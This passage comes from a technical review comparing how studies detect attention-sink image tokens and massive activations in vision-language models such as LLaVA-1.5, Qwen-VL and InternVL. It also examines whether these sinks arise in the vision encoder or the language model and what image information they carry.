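The four views identify sink image tokens by different rules. Kang and colleagues require a concentration ratio φ of at least 20, Luo and colleagues use encoder norm and φ, Ngnawé and colleagues require a massive-activation ratio Ψ of at least 1,000, and Zhang and colleagues use attention alone. Some of the disagreement between the views comes from these rules, especially φ, which works differently in LLaVA-1.5 than in most other models.

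### A ceiling that depends on the model

φ cannot exceed $\sqrt{D}$, which is 64 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it hardly separates moderate values from extreme ones. In Kang and colleagues' example from this model, the sink image token's φ was only 6% below that of the beginning-of-sequence token. But when Ngnawé and colleagues measured the activation values directly, the largest value in an image token was typically about 170 after layer 2, roughly an eighth of the largest value in the text sink.

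The ceiling on φ also rises with the width of the model. It is about 51 in Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, and about 91 in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has 8,192. Image tokens in the larger model can therefore reach a φ of 86, well above the smaller model's ceiling, without having a massive activation by the stricter measure.

### Both measures on 25 models

Ngnawé and colleagues applied both rules to the last 60% of the layers in each of their 25 models, using the same 300 photographs. Their Ψ rule also requires the value itself to be at least 100. In a separate run, they had the models caption the same photographs and checked for attention sinks without looking at hidden states. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 30% of the text's attention to the image, averaged over heads, in at least one of those layers. The table shows eleven of the models.

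| Model | Image tokens with φ ≥ 20 | Images with a token at Ψ ≥ 1,000 | Largest Ψ | Images with an attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.3% | 0% | 877 | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.4% | 0% | 370 | 4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99% | 0% | 388 | 0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 100% | 0% | 212 | 0% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0% | 0% | 60 | 0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 99% | 0% | 200 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 52% | 5,278 | 56% |
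| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98% | 13% | 21,292 | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 99% | 62% | 32,050 | 57% |
| Molmo2-8B | 90% | 100% | 27,449 | 34% |
| Pixtral-12B | 88% | 100% | 23,130 | 100% |

In 21 of the 25 models, the rule φ ≥ 20 labels between 83% and 100% of the image tokens as sinks, so it cannot isolate the few that stand out. In the other four, it selects just over 1% of the image tokens (the two LLaVA-1.5 models) or none (Janus-Pro-7B and Idefics3-8B).

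The cut-off Ψ ≥ 1,000 never selects more than 1% of the tokens, and it splits the models into two groups. In ten models, which Ngnawé and colleagues call spiking, at least some images contain a token that meets the cut-off. The share of such images ranges from 1.7% in InternVL3.5-38B to 100% in Molmo2-8B. In the other fifteen models, called non-spiking, none of the 300 images contains such a token. Each model's largest Ψ is at most 877 in the non-spiking group and at least 5,278 in the spiking group.

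The split between models is more stable than the result for a single image. Two implementations of the attention computation, which differ slightly numerically, gave different outcomes on up to 35 of a model's 200 runs, but no model changed groups. The non-spiking models also stayed below the cut-off when Ngnawé and colleagues added heavy noise to the images. Models built on the same language model always fell into the same group, though their rates could differ widely, from 13% to 100% among the three based on Qwen3-8B.

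A higher cut-off for φ would not reproduce this split. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the tokens with massive activations have a median φ of 47, so a common cut-off could not be higher than that. To exclude every token in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it would have to be above 86. Setting the cut-off by width doesn't help either, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.5-13B both have 5,120 dimensions, and the LLaVA model has tokens with a φ of nearly 59. Ngnawé and colleagues tried setting the cut-off at a fixed fraction of each model's ceiling, but this selected 26% to 99% of the tokens in the 21 models. Tuning the cut-off in each model to select, say, 1% of the tokens would select 1% even in a model that has no massive activations.

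### Large values in ordinary tokens

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* gives the same warning about φ for two models that take video, audio and text, Qwen2.5-Omni and video-SALMONN2+. The number of tokens with φ ≥ 20 grows with depth, and in the last layers of video-SALMONN2+ nearly all of the 11,140 input tokens meet this threshold. When the question was whether a helicopter was visible, the rule even selected tokens that showed the helicopter.

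The paper traces the problem to the sink dimensions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, dimensions 458 and 2570 have values above 6 in 87% and 90% of all tokens, so a large value there doesn't distinguish sinks from other tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, the typical image token has a value in the sink dimensions only about four times the layer's median.

Cut-offs also transfer badly between two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. Raising the cut-off from 20 to 30 reduces the selected share from 10–15% to about 0.1% or less in the 3-billion-parameter model, but only from 25–33% to 6–8% in the 7-billion-parameter one. (Ngnawé and colleagues report 98% for the larger model at a cut-off of 20, but they counted only image tokens and left out the early layers.)

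The paper recommends the older rule based on the layer's median, because it selects a single token. But that token is always at the start of the prompt, so the rule selects no image tokens in these models. This fits with Ngnawé and colleagues classing Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as non-spiking. The single token is also much more important than the others that the φ ≥ 20 rule selects. Disabling the sink dimensions at that token reduced accuracy on an audio-visual benchmark from 71.6% to zero, while disabling them at all the others left it at 71.1%.

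### LLaVA-1.5 is in the non-spiking group

Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 are non-spiking, so most earlier findings about sink image tokens come from a model whose image tokens have no massive activations by the original criterion. Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, the only other models from Kang and colleagues' six that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, are also non-spiking.

LLaVA-1.5-7B only just misses the cut-off, however. In 294 of the 300 images, its largest Ψ is between 500 and 1,000. If the cut-off were 500 instead of 1,000, the share of images with a massive activation would rise from zero to about 98%, and the model would count as spiking. Ngnawé and colleagues placed the cut-off above this band on purpose. They had reasons besides the number itself. LLaVA-1.5-7B has no later layer that writes a large value into an image token, and its largest value is only 1.1 times the second largest. In nine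 of the ten spiking models, the largest is 18 to 378 times the second largest. (The exception, Molmo2-8B, also has a ratio of 1.1.)

LLaVA-1.5-7B's sink tokens are therefore unusual despite the label "non-spiking". Typically four tokens per image have a Ψ above 100, and seven or eight have φ ≥ 20. A small group stands out on both measures, but its size and how extreme it appears depend on which measure is used.

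φ works well as a detector in this model because the sink dimensions are small in most of its image tokens. Fan and colleagues used the cut-off of 20 to label its sinks, as did Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, a study of methods that delete image tokens to save computation. That choice is reasonable for LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the same rule, a study of Qwen2-VL-7B would label almost the whole picture a sink.

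Within the LLaVA family, φ selects almost the same share of tokens in the 7B and 13B models, even though the values are much smaller in the 13B model. In the 13B model, only 23% of images contain a token whose value and Ψ are both at least 100, compared with all images in the 7B model.

### How well each measure tracks attention

Attention is an independent check on the split by Ψ and mostly supports it. Ngnawé and colleagues measured attention on yes-or-no questions, short-answer questions and captions. Across nine of the ten spiking models combined, about 97% of the runs with a massive activation also had an attention sink, nearly always on the same token. Fewer than 1% of these models' runs without a massive activation had a sink. The criterion φ ≥ 20 could not have separated these two groups of runs, because in these models it selects tokens in every image.

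Molmo2-8B is the exception, because every run has a massive activation but only 24% to 34% of runs have an attention sink. The 30% rule may partly explain this. Molmo2-8B typically has seven tokens with massive activations per image, and if they split all the attention on the image equally, each would get only about 14%.

The same problem affects LLaVA-1.5-7B, where only one of 797 runs had a sink by this rule. In the layer where its share was highest, the most-attended image token typically received 7% of the attention on the image. That is far below 30% but about 40 times an even share among 576 tokens. The rule can therefore miss the sinks in a model that has several moderate ones and no dominant one.

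Zhang and colleagues sorted their models by attention alone, and they used different photographs and a different cut-off from Ngnawé and colleagues. The two studies agree on all five of the models that are also among Ngnawé and colleagues' 25. Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B have both massive activations and attention sinks, and Qwen3-VL-2B has neither.

The two studies agree less on how common sinks are. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 3.9 sinks per photograph in Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues found at least one massive activation in only 13% of their images in the same model. The photographs in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are much larger and produce thousands of image tokens, so more tokens may become sinks. Running both measures on the same large photographs would test whether image size explains the difference.

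### Sinks without massive activations

Some non-spiking models also have attention sinks. PaliGemma 2-3B had one in 47 of 300 captioning runs, Molmo-7B-D in 31 of 300, and LLaVA-1.5-13B in 50 of 297 runs with short-answer questions. PaliGemma 2-3B is the only one of the three whose image tokens can attend to the question, so their hidden states can change with the prompt. Gemma-4's image sinks probably belong here too, because their norms are ordinary.

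An experiment on the spiking models separates massive activations from attention sinks more directly. Ngnawé and colleagues removed the trigger direction from the input to the switch block's feed-forward network, so that the block could no longer write its usual massive activation. In Pixtral-12B, the typical peak Ψ fell from about 17,300 to 664. The peak was below the cut-off in every run, but the attention sink always remained. In InternVL3.5-8B, a third of the runs still had a massive activation after the edit, but none had an attention sink.

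RMSNorm may explain the result for Pixtral-12B, because the attention heads receive the hidden state only after this normalization. If a token's other entries are of typical size, a value 664 times the median dominates the rescaled vector almost as completely as one 17,300 times the median, and φ would be about 71 in both cases. The edit could therefore leave the token's key nearly unchanged. Testing this would require measuring the keys before and after the edit, and the explanation doesn't account for the result for InternVL3.5-8B.

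*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) reports a sink that appears in the late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Attention from the end of the prompt to the video fades through most of the network, then jumps at layer 31 (of 36, numbered from 0) and stays high through the last layer. This late attention goes to a few tokens, generally the first token of a video frame, whose hidden states have much larger norms than those of other tokens. Their largest values are in dimensions 318, 1874 and 1819, as are the text sink's.

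These tokens have the shared dimensions that Kang and colleagues described, but not the early onset. They may not reach a Ψ of 1,000 either. Suharitdamrong and colleagues did not compute Ψ, but on still images it never exceeds 171 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose sink dimensions include 318 and 1874. Ψ could be different on video, which Ngnawé and colleagues did not test.

### Which claims depend on the measure

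Kang and colleagues saw directly in the hidden states that sink image tokens and the text sink share their dimensions, so this finding does not depend on a cut-off. It also holds for the much larger values in the spiking models and the late sinks in video. The claim that sink image tokens in general have massive activations is weaker. It holds for LLaVA-1.5-7B only under a looser definition than the original, and φ ≥ 20 cannot support it in models where nearly every token meets that threshold.

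Luo and colleagues' evidence for sinks that arise in the encoder also holds, because they select these tokens by their norm in the encoder and measure their attention separately. Their evidence for sinks that arise in the language model is sound in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where φ is selective. In InternVL2.5-4B, however, they use a cut-off of only 4. That model's language model is from the Qwen2.5 family, and in the Qwen2.5-based models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, at least 98% of image tokens pass even a cut-off of 20. The cut-off of 4 therefore probably admits many ordinary tokens, which would explain why the supposed sinks draw so little extra attention.

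Ψ determines which tokens the switch-block account needs to explain. Attention supports that choice in nine of the ten spiking models, so the account doesn't just reflect the cut-off. But the account leaves out the weaker sinks in LLaVA-1.5 and cannot explain sinks that form without a massive activation.

Zhang and colleagues found that sinks have keys aligned with the text sink's. This finding depends on the high attention cut-off Zhang and colleagues used, but not on either ratio. The sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B typically fall below that cut-off.

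## Vision encoder or language model as the source

Whether sink image tokens come from the vision encoder or the language model depends on three questions: which component determines the dimensions where the large values appear, which one produces those values, and which one determines which patch receives them. The answers can differ, and most of the evidence bears on only one of the three.

### What fixes the dimensions

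The dimensions that image sinks share with the text sink come from the language model. The InternVL3.5 models all come from one developer, but their sink dimension changes with the language model. It is 4 with Qwen3-4B, 2276 with Qwen3-8B, and 731 with both Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B come from three different developers, but all use Qwen3-8B and have sink dimension 2276.

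Training with images leaves these dimensions in place even when it changes the text sink in other ways. Ngnawé and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the same text-only input. In the vision-language model, the text sink had moved from the second token to the third, and its value appeared one layer later and was much smaller. Both models used the same dimensions, 4675 and 3094.

Luo and colleagues found that sinks that originate in the vision encoder peak in the other set of dimensions. The encoder alone can't determine those dimensions either, because the peaks became stable only during fine-tuning, while the encoder was frozen.

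### What writes the values

The language model's feed-forward networks produce the massive activations, and in the Qwen-based models, the text-only base model could already produce them. Ngnawé and colleagues applied the base model's feed-forward weights at the switch block to the vision-language model's image tokens. In the sink dimension, the weights produced values between 3,000 and 22,000 for the token that would become the sink, and between 1 and 13 for any other token.

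They then tested how much of the rest of the network the text-only base could replace. The vision-language model processed the image up to a given layer, and the base ran the remaining layers. For the images where the intact model had a massive activation, the table shows how often one formed on the same token in the combined model.

| Model | Base runs every layer | Base takes over three layers before the switch | One layer before | At the switch |
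|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 4% | 48% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0% | 8% | 76% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0% | 45% | 54% | 66% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 0% | 6% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

In these eight models, the base language model never produces the massive activation on the right token when it receives only the vectors from the projector, and it almost never produces one on any other token. It usually produces the activation on the right token when it receives the state that enters the switch block. The base model can therefore write the value, but its own earlier layers don't bring the image token close enough to the trigger direction. In most of these models, the last few layers before the switch block make a large difference.

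Earlier layers matter too. Ngnawé and colleagues ran the swap in reverse with Qwen3-VL-4B, taking the first 13 layers from the base model and the rest from the vision-language model. Massive activations then formed in 1% of images, compared with 85% when all the layers came from the vision-language model under the same conditions. Fine-tuning had changed the weights of each layer by 14% to 28%, and these changes evidently matter in both early and late layers.

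The text-only base model was not trained on image tokens, so its failure in these tests could be partly due to unfamiliar input rather than the lack of a specific alignment.

In Pixtral-12B, by contrast, the sink doesn't require fine-tuning the language model. Pixtral's text-only base, Mistral-NeMo-12B, produced the massive activation in all 150 images when given the vectors from Pixtral's vision encoder and projector, and it did so on the same token as Pixtral.

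LLaVA-OneVision-7B shows that training can also prevent a massive activation. The model has none by the strict criterion, but its base, Qwen2-7B, produced one in 85% of images when given the same input vectors. The figure was 73% when LLaVA-OneVision ran the first layer and the base ran the rest, and zero when LLaVA-OneVision ran the first two layers. Its second layer must therefore change the token so that it no longer triggers the base's text switch.

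### Comparisons that swap a component

Comparing finished models is a coarser test, but it shows that the language model has the most influence on whether image sinks form. Zhang and colleagues compare InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share a vision encoder but use language models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, respectively. Image sinks take 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The 14-billion-parameter models differ in the same direction. Ngnawé and colleagues found massive activations in none of 300 images for InternVL3-14B and in 69% for InternVL3.5-14B.

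The models in each pair differ in more than their language model, because the two lines were trained and released separately. The language model's family also doesn't determine the result by itself. In the two smallest Qwen3-based models that Zhang and colleagues tested, sinks receive only 12% of the attention on the image in Qwen3-VL-2B and 8% in InternVL3.5-2B.

Ngnawé and colleagues made the opposite comparison, between models that share a base but differ in their encoder, projector and training with images. Five of their 18 base models appear in more than one vision-language model:

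| Base language model | Share of images with a massive activation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B 75%, InternVL3.5-4B 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B 13%, InternVL3.5-8B 62%, Molmo2-8B 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B 47%, InternVL3.5-38B 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B, Molmo-7B-D and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, all 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, both 0% |

Among models built on the same base, Qwen3-8B, the share varies by 87 percentage points. Yet in each row, either all the models spike or none do. If the ten spiking models were assigned at random among the 25, this pattern would hold in all five rows less than 1% of the time.

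This is good evidence that the base language model limits which vision-language models can have massive activations in their image tokens, but five bases are a small sample, and LLaVA-OneVision's base, Qwen2-7B, weakens the case. Qwen2-7B produces massive activations when given LLaVA-OneVision's input vectors, so it seems possible for a vision-language model built on it to produce them too. The three developers who used this base may just not have trained such a model.

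The table also shows that Qwen3-VL has the higher rate of massive activations on the 4B and 32B bases, while InternVL3.5 has the higher rate on the 8B base, so it doesn't show that either line's encoder and training reliably produce more of them. Each comparison changes more than the encoder, so they can't isolate its effect on how often sinks form.

### What determines the patch

Which patch becomes the sink depends on the image, and the language model gets all its information about the image through the encoder. The sink patch may already be fixed by the vectors that enter the language model, or the language model's layers may determine it. This seems to differ between models.

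In Pixtral-12B, the language model's input vectors determine which image token becomes the sink. The base model reproduces this choice in every image, and when Ngnawé and colleagues swapped the future sink's input vector with another token's, the massive activation always moved with the vector. The activation appears in Pixtral's third layer, so the language model has little opportunity to change the outcome.

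In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the large values appear even earlier, in the second layer, and the tokens that will become sinks are also recognisable at the input. Fan and colleagues found that tokens that first become sinks in the language model already resemble each other across images when they leave the projector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, although they don't yet behave like sinks. Fan and colleagues conclude that training leads the model to pick out a small, consistent set of image tokens from the beginning.

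Similarity across images can't be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues describe a large group of "dead" tokens that also look alike in different images but receive little attention. Sink and dead tokens together make up about 40% of the image tokens in their analysis. If about ten of LLaVA's 576 image tokens are sinks, about 220 would be dead.

The particular direction that the sinks share may set them apart. Fan and colleagues compared image tokens with every word vector in the language model's vocabulary. The sinks that arise in the language model were closest to the word fragment "jav", and the high-norm encoder tokens were closest to "igh". The fragments mean nothing in themselves, but the researchers could use them as labels to locate both groups before the language model had processed the image. This supports the view that LLaVA-1.5-7B has two distinct groups of sink tokens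 and suggests that the encoder and projector largely determine which tokens belong to each.

In most models with a deep switch block, the language model has more influence on which image token becomes the sink. Qwen3-VL-4B is a clear example. It receives encoder features both as image tokens and through DeepStack, which adds features from several encoder layers to the hidden states in the language model's early layers. It also numbers image tokens by row and column instead of in one sequence. When Ngnawé and colleagues removed the DeepStack features and kept the two-dimensional positions, the share of images with a massive activation fell from 78% to 57%, and the strongest image token was the original sink in only 11% of images. When they restored DeepStack and used one-dimensional positions, 87% of images had a massive activation, and the strongest token was the original sink in 29%.

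So it is fairly easy to change which patch becomes the sink without stopping sinks from forming. Corrupting the image also does this in some models. Ngnawé and colleagues applied noise, blur, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. In the three larger Qwen3-VL models, the massive activation moved to a different patch in 85% to 100% of the runs that had one both before and after corruption. The figure was only 2% to 20% in Pixtral-12B and 6% to 14% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

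Swapping the input vectors also moves the massive activation most reliably in those two models. Plausibly, the sink's location is more stable when the input already determines it than when it depends on many later interactions between tokens. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B has its switch at layer 39 of 64. The token that will become its sink is already distinct at the input, but the base model's layers can't put it in the right state by the time it reaches the switch.

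### Conflicting results on encoder-born tokens

Luo and colleagues report that high-norm encoder tokens receive about seven times as much attention in the language model as ordinary image tokens, but Fan and colleagues report that the language model "largely disregards" the high-norm tokens. Both papers study LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict.

| | Luo and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
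|---|---|---|
| Encoder layer used to find the tokens | Second-to-last | Last |
| Norm cut-off | 100 | 75 |
| Attention measure | Average weight from the answer's tokens, compared with other image tokens | Described in words, without a figure |
| Result | High attention | Little attention |

The cut-offs are probably not the cause, even though Fan and colleagues took their value of 75 from work that had set it for OpenCLIP, a different encoder. In the layer that Luo and colleagues used, few tokens have norms between 75 and 100, so the two cut-offs would select nearly the same ones.

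The choice of layer could matter more. LLaVA's projector passes the language model features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, but Fan and colleagues selected tokens by their norm in a different layer. Luo and colleagues believe, from their comparison with InternVL, that the high-norm signal is weaker in the last layer. A patch could have a high norm in one layer but not in the other, so the two papers could be describing partly different tokens.

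However, Fan and colleagues' own data suggest that the overlap is large. For each of 1,000 images, they averaged the vectors of the high-norm tokens, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across images. True high-norm tokens should be this similar if, as Choi and colleagues describe, the projector spreads the same enormous encoder entry over all of them in the same way.

Because these vectors are almost the same, they produce almost the same keys, at least in the first layers, so the attention they receive shouldn't depend much on the image. Different photographs are therefore unlikely to explain the conflict.

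The remaining possible explanation is that the two groups measured attention differently. Each encoder-born sink gets only about 1% of the attention on the image, which is high compared with an ordinary image token but tiny compared with the text sink, so someone comparing it with the text sink could fairly call it disregarded. That doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Fan and colleagues contrast encoder-born tokens with the sinks that arise in the language model, and Luo and colleagues found that those two kinds receive nearly equal attention. The papers may have looked at different layers of the language model, or at attention from different text tokens.

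The evidence for high attention is currently stronger. Luo and colleagues found the same relation between norm and attention in three other models, and Choi and colleagues, who also selected tokens in the encoder's second-to-last layer, found high attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The results of Ngnawé and colleagues don't help settle the dispute, because the researchers excluded image tokens that enter the language model with massive values and didn't sort the rest by encoder norm. A direct test would measure attention to the tokens that each paper selects, layer by layer in the same run.

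### Moving the high norms out of the image

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder itself. They had found that a few neurons in the feed-forward networks create the high-norm tokens. In a base-size OpenCLIP encoder, fewer than ten neurons in one layer had consistently large activations at those patches. To move the high norms out of the patches, they added a blank token to the encoder's input. They copied each of these neurons' highest activation to the blank token, then set the neuron's activation to zero at every patch. The high norms then appeared in the added token, which they call a test-time register because it requires no retraining.

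They applied this to LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which combines a CLIP encoder with a Llama 3 language model. They selected 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons and didn't pass the register on to the language model. Before the change, the high-norm patches showed up as bright spots in the language model's attention map, averaged over all layers and heads, but these spots were gone afterwards. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

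The weights of the projector and the language model stayed the same, so the change in the encoder must have caused the change in attention. This is better evidence than a correlation between norm and attention, and it supports Luo and colleagues. But it consists of example images, with no measurement of attention across a dataset, and it comes from a different language model than the one in dispute.

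The edit takes effect partway through the encoder, so it may have changed the vectors of ordinary patches as well as those of the high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues did not examine the language model's hidden states, so it is unknown how the edit affected the dimensions in which the model's sink tokens have massive activations.

### An experiment that would separate the sources

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, sinks that form in the language model have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, while sinks that come from the encoder have them in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. Because both sets are known, this model is the natural choice for the missing experiment, which would change only the encoder's high-norm tokens and record the language model's activations in both sets of dimensions.

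The edit should come after the encoder has finished, so that no other patch changes. Choi and colleagues traced most of a high-norm token's length to encoder dimension 650. One could therefore reduce just that entry to a typical value $m$:

$$v_j'[650] = m, \qquad v_j'[d] = v_j[d] \ \text{ for all } d \neq 650$$

The projector and the language model would then process the image as usual. If the large encoder entry makes these tokens sinks, their peaks in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263 should disappear, and the attention they receive should fall to that of an ordinary token. If the peaks and the high attention both remain, something else in the encoder's output must make these tokens sinks.

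If the seven or so sinks that originate in the language model stay on the same patches after the edit, with the same values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, they don't depend on the high-norm tokens. If one of them disappears or a new one appears, the two kinds of sink interact. Choi and colleagues' counts suggest that many sinks that originate in the encoder also have a large value in dimension 2533, and the edit would show whether that value depends on the encoder's large entry.

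The reverse edit would write the large entry into an ordinary patch. If that patch then peaked in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263 and received high attention, the entry would be sufficient as well as necessary. A control experiment could make an equally large change in another encoder dimension, since any vector with a very large norm might disturb the language model.

Test-time registers would be a useful second version of the experiment because they remove the high norms at their source and leave the encoder working normally. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the responsible neurons in OpenCLIP without providing a register, its accuracy at classifying ImageNet images dropped by about 20%. If the language model's sinks changed after that intervention, the change could just reflect a damaged encoder.

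## Whether sink tokens carry information about the image

Researchers also disagree about what high-norm encoder tokens contain, although the measurements on both sides can be correct. Luo and colleagues conclude that the tokens hold a summary of the image, while Fan and colleagues conclude that they are placeholders, nearly the same in every image.

### Probing the encoder's tokens

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from a vector inside a model. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If the probe does well on images outside its training set, the vector must contain information about the property.

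Luo and colleagues trained probes on the output of vision encoders for photographs from MS-COCO. For each image, they averaged the vectors of the high-norm tokens and, for comparison, the vectors of five ordinary tokens picked at random. The probes were trained to identify the object (from ten common categories), the brightness (from four levels set by the researchers), the quarter of the picture that contained the object, and the number of objects (from one to four). Each task used 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing.

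| Task | Chance | CLIP, ordinary | CLIP, high-norm | SigLIP, ordinary | SigLIP, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | 10.0% | 51.2% | 86.5% | 64.7% | 85.0% |
| Lighting | 25.0% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 72.2% |
| Position | 25.0% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Count | 25.0% | 44.7% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 59.9% |

The high-norm tokens are much better for identifying the object and the lighting, and somewhat better for counting. They contain little information about where the object is. CLIP's 1.5-point gap on position is within sampling error for 1,000 test images. We would expect this pattern if the tokens held a rough summary of the image, and the pattern resembles what Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2.

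Five random patches are a weak comparison, though, because they can easily miss the object. A patch on the object, or the average of all ordinary tokens, might do as well as the high-norm tokens. The probes therefore show that high-norm tokens contain more about the whole image than a few random patches do, but not that they contain anything the language model couldn't get from the other 570 or so tokens.

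### Turning tokens into words

A probe is trained separately, so its success doesn't show that the language model can use the same information. Luo and colleagues tested this more directly by passing image tokens through all the layers of the language model and recording which words it predicted from each token. They blocked all attention to image tokens, so a token could not pick up information from other patches.

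The experiment used 300 images with a cat as the main object and 300 with a person. The high-norm tokens were strongly associated with words for the main object, and the ordinary tokens much less so. The language model's own weights can therefore turn these tokens' content into suitable words, at least for these two very common categories.

Luo and colleagues' third piece of evidence is weaker. In three example images, they mapped which patches attend to a given token in CLIP's second-to-last layer. A high-norm token received attention from patches all over the foreground or background, while an ordinary token received it mainly from neighbouring patches. They infer that high-norm tokens capture broad context. But these maps show where a token's content goes, so they don't establish that the content came from a broad area. Any attention sink would also receive attention from many patches.

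### Nearly identical vectors with different content

Fan and colleagues conclude that the high-norm tokens largely reflect "input-independent redundancy", mainly because the average high-norm tokens of different images have a cosine similarity above 0.99. The variance of these similarities is below 0.00001 over 1,000 images. They also report that deleting the tokens doesn't lower the model's scores.

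A high cosine similarity doesn't rule out image-specific information, however. Suppose the high-norm tokens of two images are

$$x_1 = c + s_1, \qquad x_2 = c + s_2$$

where $c$ is a shared component of length 100, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are image-specific parts of length 10. If all three are perpendicular to one another, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|s\|^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 0.990$$

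A linear probe can still tell the two apart without difficulty. If it uses the weights $w = s_1 - s_2$, its scores are

$$w \cdot x_1 = 100, \qquad w \cdot x_2 = -100$$

The shared component $c$ is perpendicular to $w$, so it adds nothing to either score. Making $c$ ten times longer would raise the cosine to 0.9999 and leave the scores unchanged.

A better test of whether the tokens depend on the image would subtract their average over all images before computing the cosine similarity. With 1,000 images built like the two above, the similarity would then drop from 0.99 to about zero.

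The probes show that the real tokens have image-specific parts. Luo and colleagues' probe identified the object from CLIP's high-norm tokens with 86.5% accuracy. If those tokens were the same in every image, no probe could do better than chance, which is 10%. The two groups selected their tokens in different encoder layers, but the selections probably overlap a great deal. The probes used vectors from before the projector, and the projector could in principle remove the image-specific part. The word experiment suggests that it doesn't, because the tokens in that experiment had already passed through the projector.

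In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shared component probably comes from the very large entry in dimension 650 of the encoder, which Choi and colleagues traced through the projector. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that massive activations can dominate measures of length and similarity, and they name Fan and colleagues' work as one of the analyses this can affect.

A large shared component would also explain why Fan and colleagues found the high-norm tokens closest to the word fragment "igh". In the example above, a word vector that points exactly along $s_1$ has a cosine of 0.10 with $x_1$. An unrelated word vector with a cosine of 0.15 to $c$ would be closer to $x_1$, and the same word would be closest for every image. Luo and colleagues' method is less affected by this problem, because the language model's layers can amplify the image-specific part before the word is read out.

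The clusters of near-identical tokens also seem to occur only with certain encoders. Fan and colleagues found them in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which also uses CLIP, but not in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

### The same disagreement about DINOv2

Lappe and Giese (2025) had already made this point about DINOv2 in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*. Darcet and colleagues had trained probes and found global information in the high-norm tokens. Haoqi Wang, Tong Zhang and Mathieu Salzmann (2024) had compared the tokens by cosine similarity and concluded that they did not depend on the image.

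Lappe and Giese studied the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the extra tokens that take over the role of high-norm patches. For the register with the highest norm, the average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989. By the formula above, this still allows image-specific parts about 3% as long as the shared part. A few extreme dimensions dominated the similarity, and the normalization step before attention scaled them down. The matrices that produce keys and values can also give them little or no weight. Attention heads may therefore still be able to use the rest of the register's content, even though these dimensions make it look constant.

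They also tested whether the encoder uses this content. In the last attention layer, they let the class token take information only from the registers or only from the patches. They then checked how well each version reproduced the differences between images in the normal output. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced these differences almost perfectly. In the largest model, the registers did better than the patches.

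This seems to conflict with the finding by Sun and colleagues that replacing every register with its average barely lowers ImageNet accuracy. However, Lappe and Giese's comparison left out what the class token carries over from earlier layers, which may be enough for classification. The encoder could also use the registers without depending on them, if it can get the same information from the patches when the registers don't hold it.

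### From the hidden state to the output

Choi and colleagues state explicitly that information can be present in a token without the model using it. For a sink token to affect the answer through attention, its information must reach the value vector. If $\tilde{c}$ and $\tilde{s}$ are the shared and image-specific parts after RMSNorm, the value vector is

$$v = W_V(\tilde{c} + \tilde{s}) = W_V\tilde{c} + W_V\tilde{s}$$

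The matrix $W_V$ could suppress the shared part, so that the token passes on mostly image-specific information, or it could suppress the image-specific part, so that the token adds the same vector for every image. Measuring how much the value vectors of encoder-born sinks vary between images would distinguish these cases, which neither a probe on $x$ nor a cosine between hidden states can do.

Luo and colleagues found that LLaVA does well on some questions about the image as a whole when its only visual input is the sink tokens that form in the vision encoder. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' deletion result if the ordinary tokens contain the same information. The language model could then use the information in the sink tokens but would rarely need it.

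### Sinks that form in the language model

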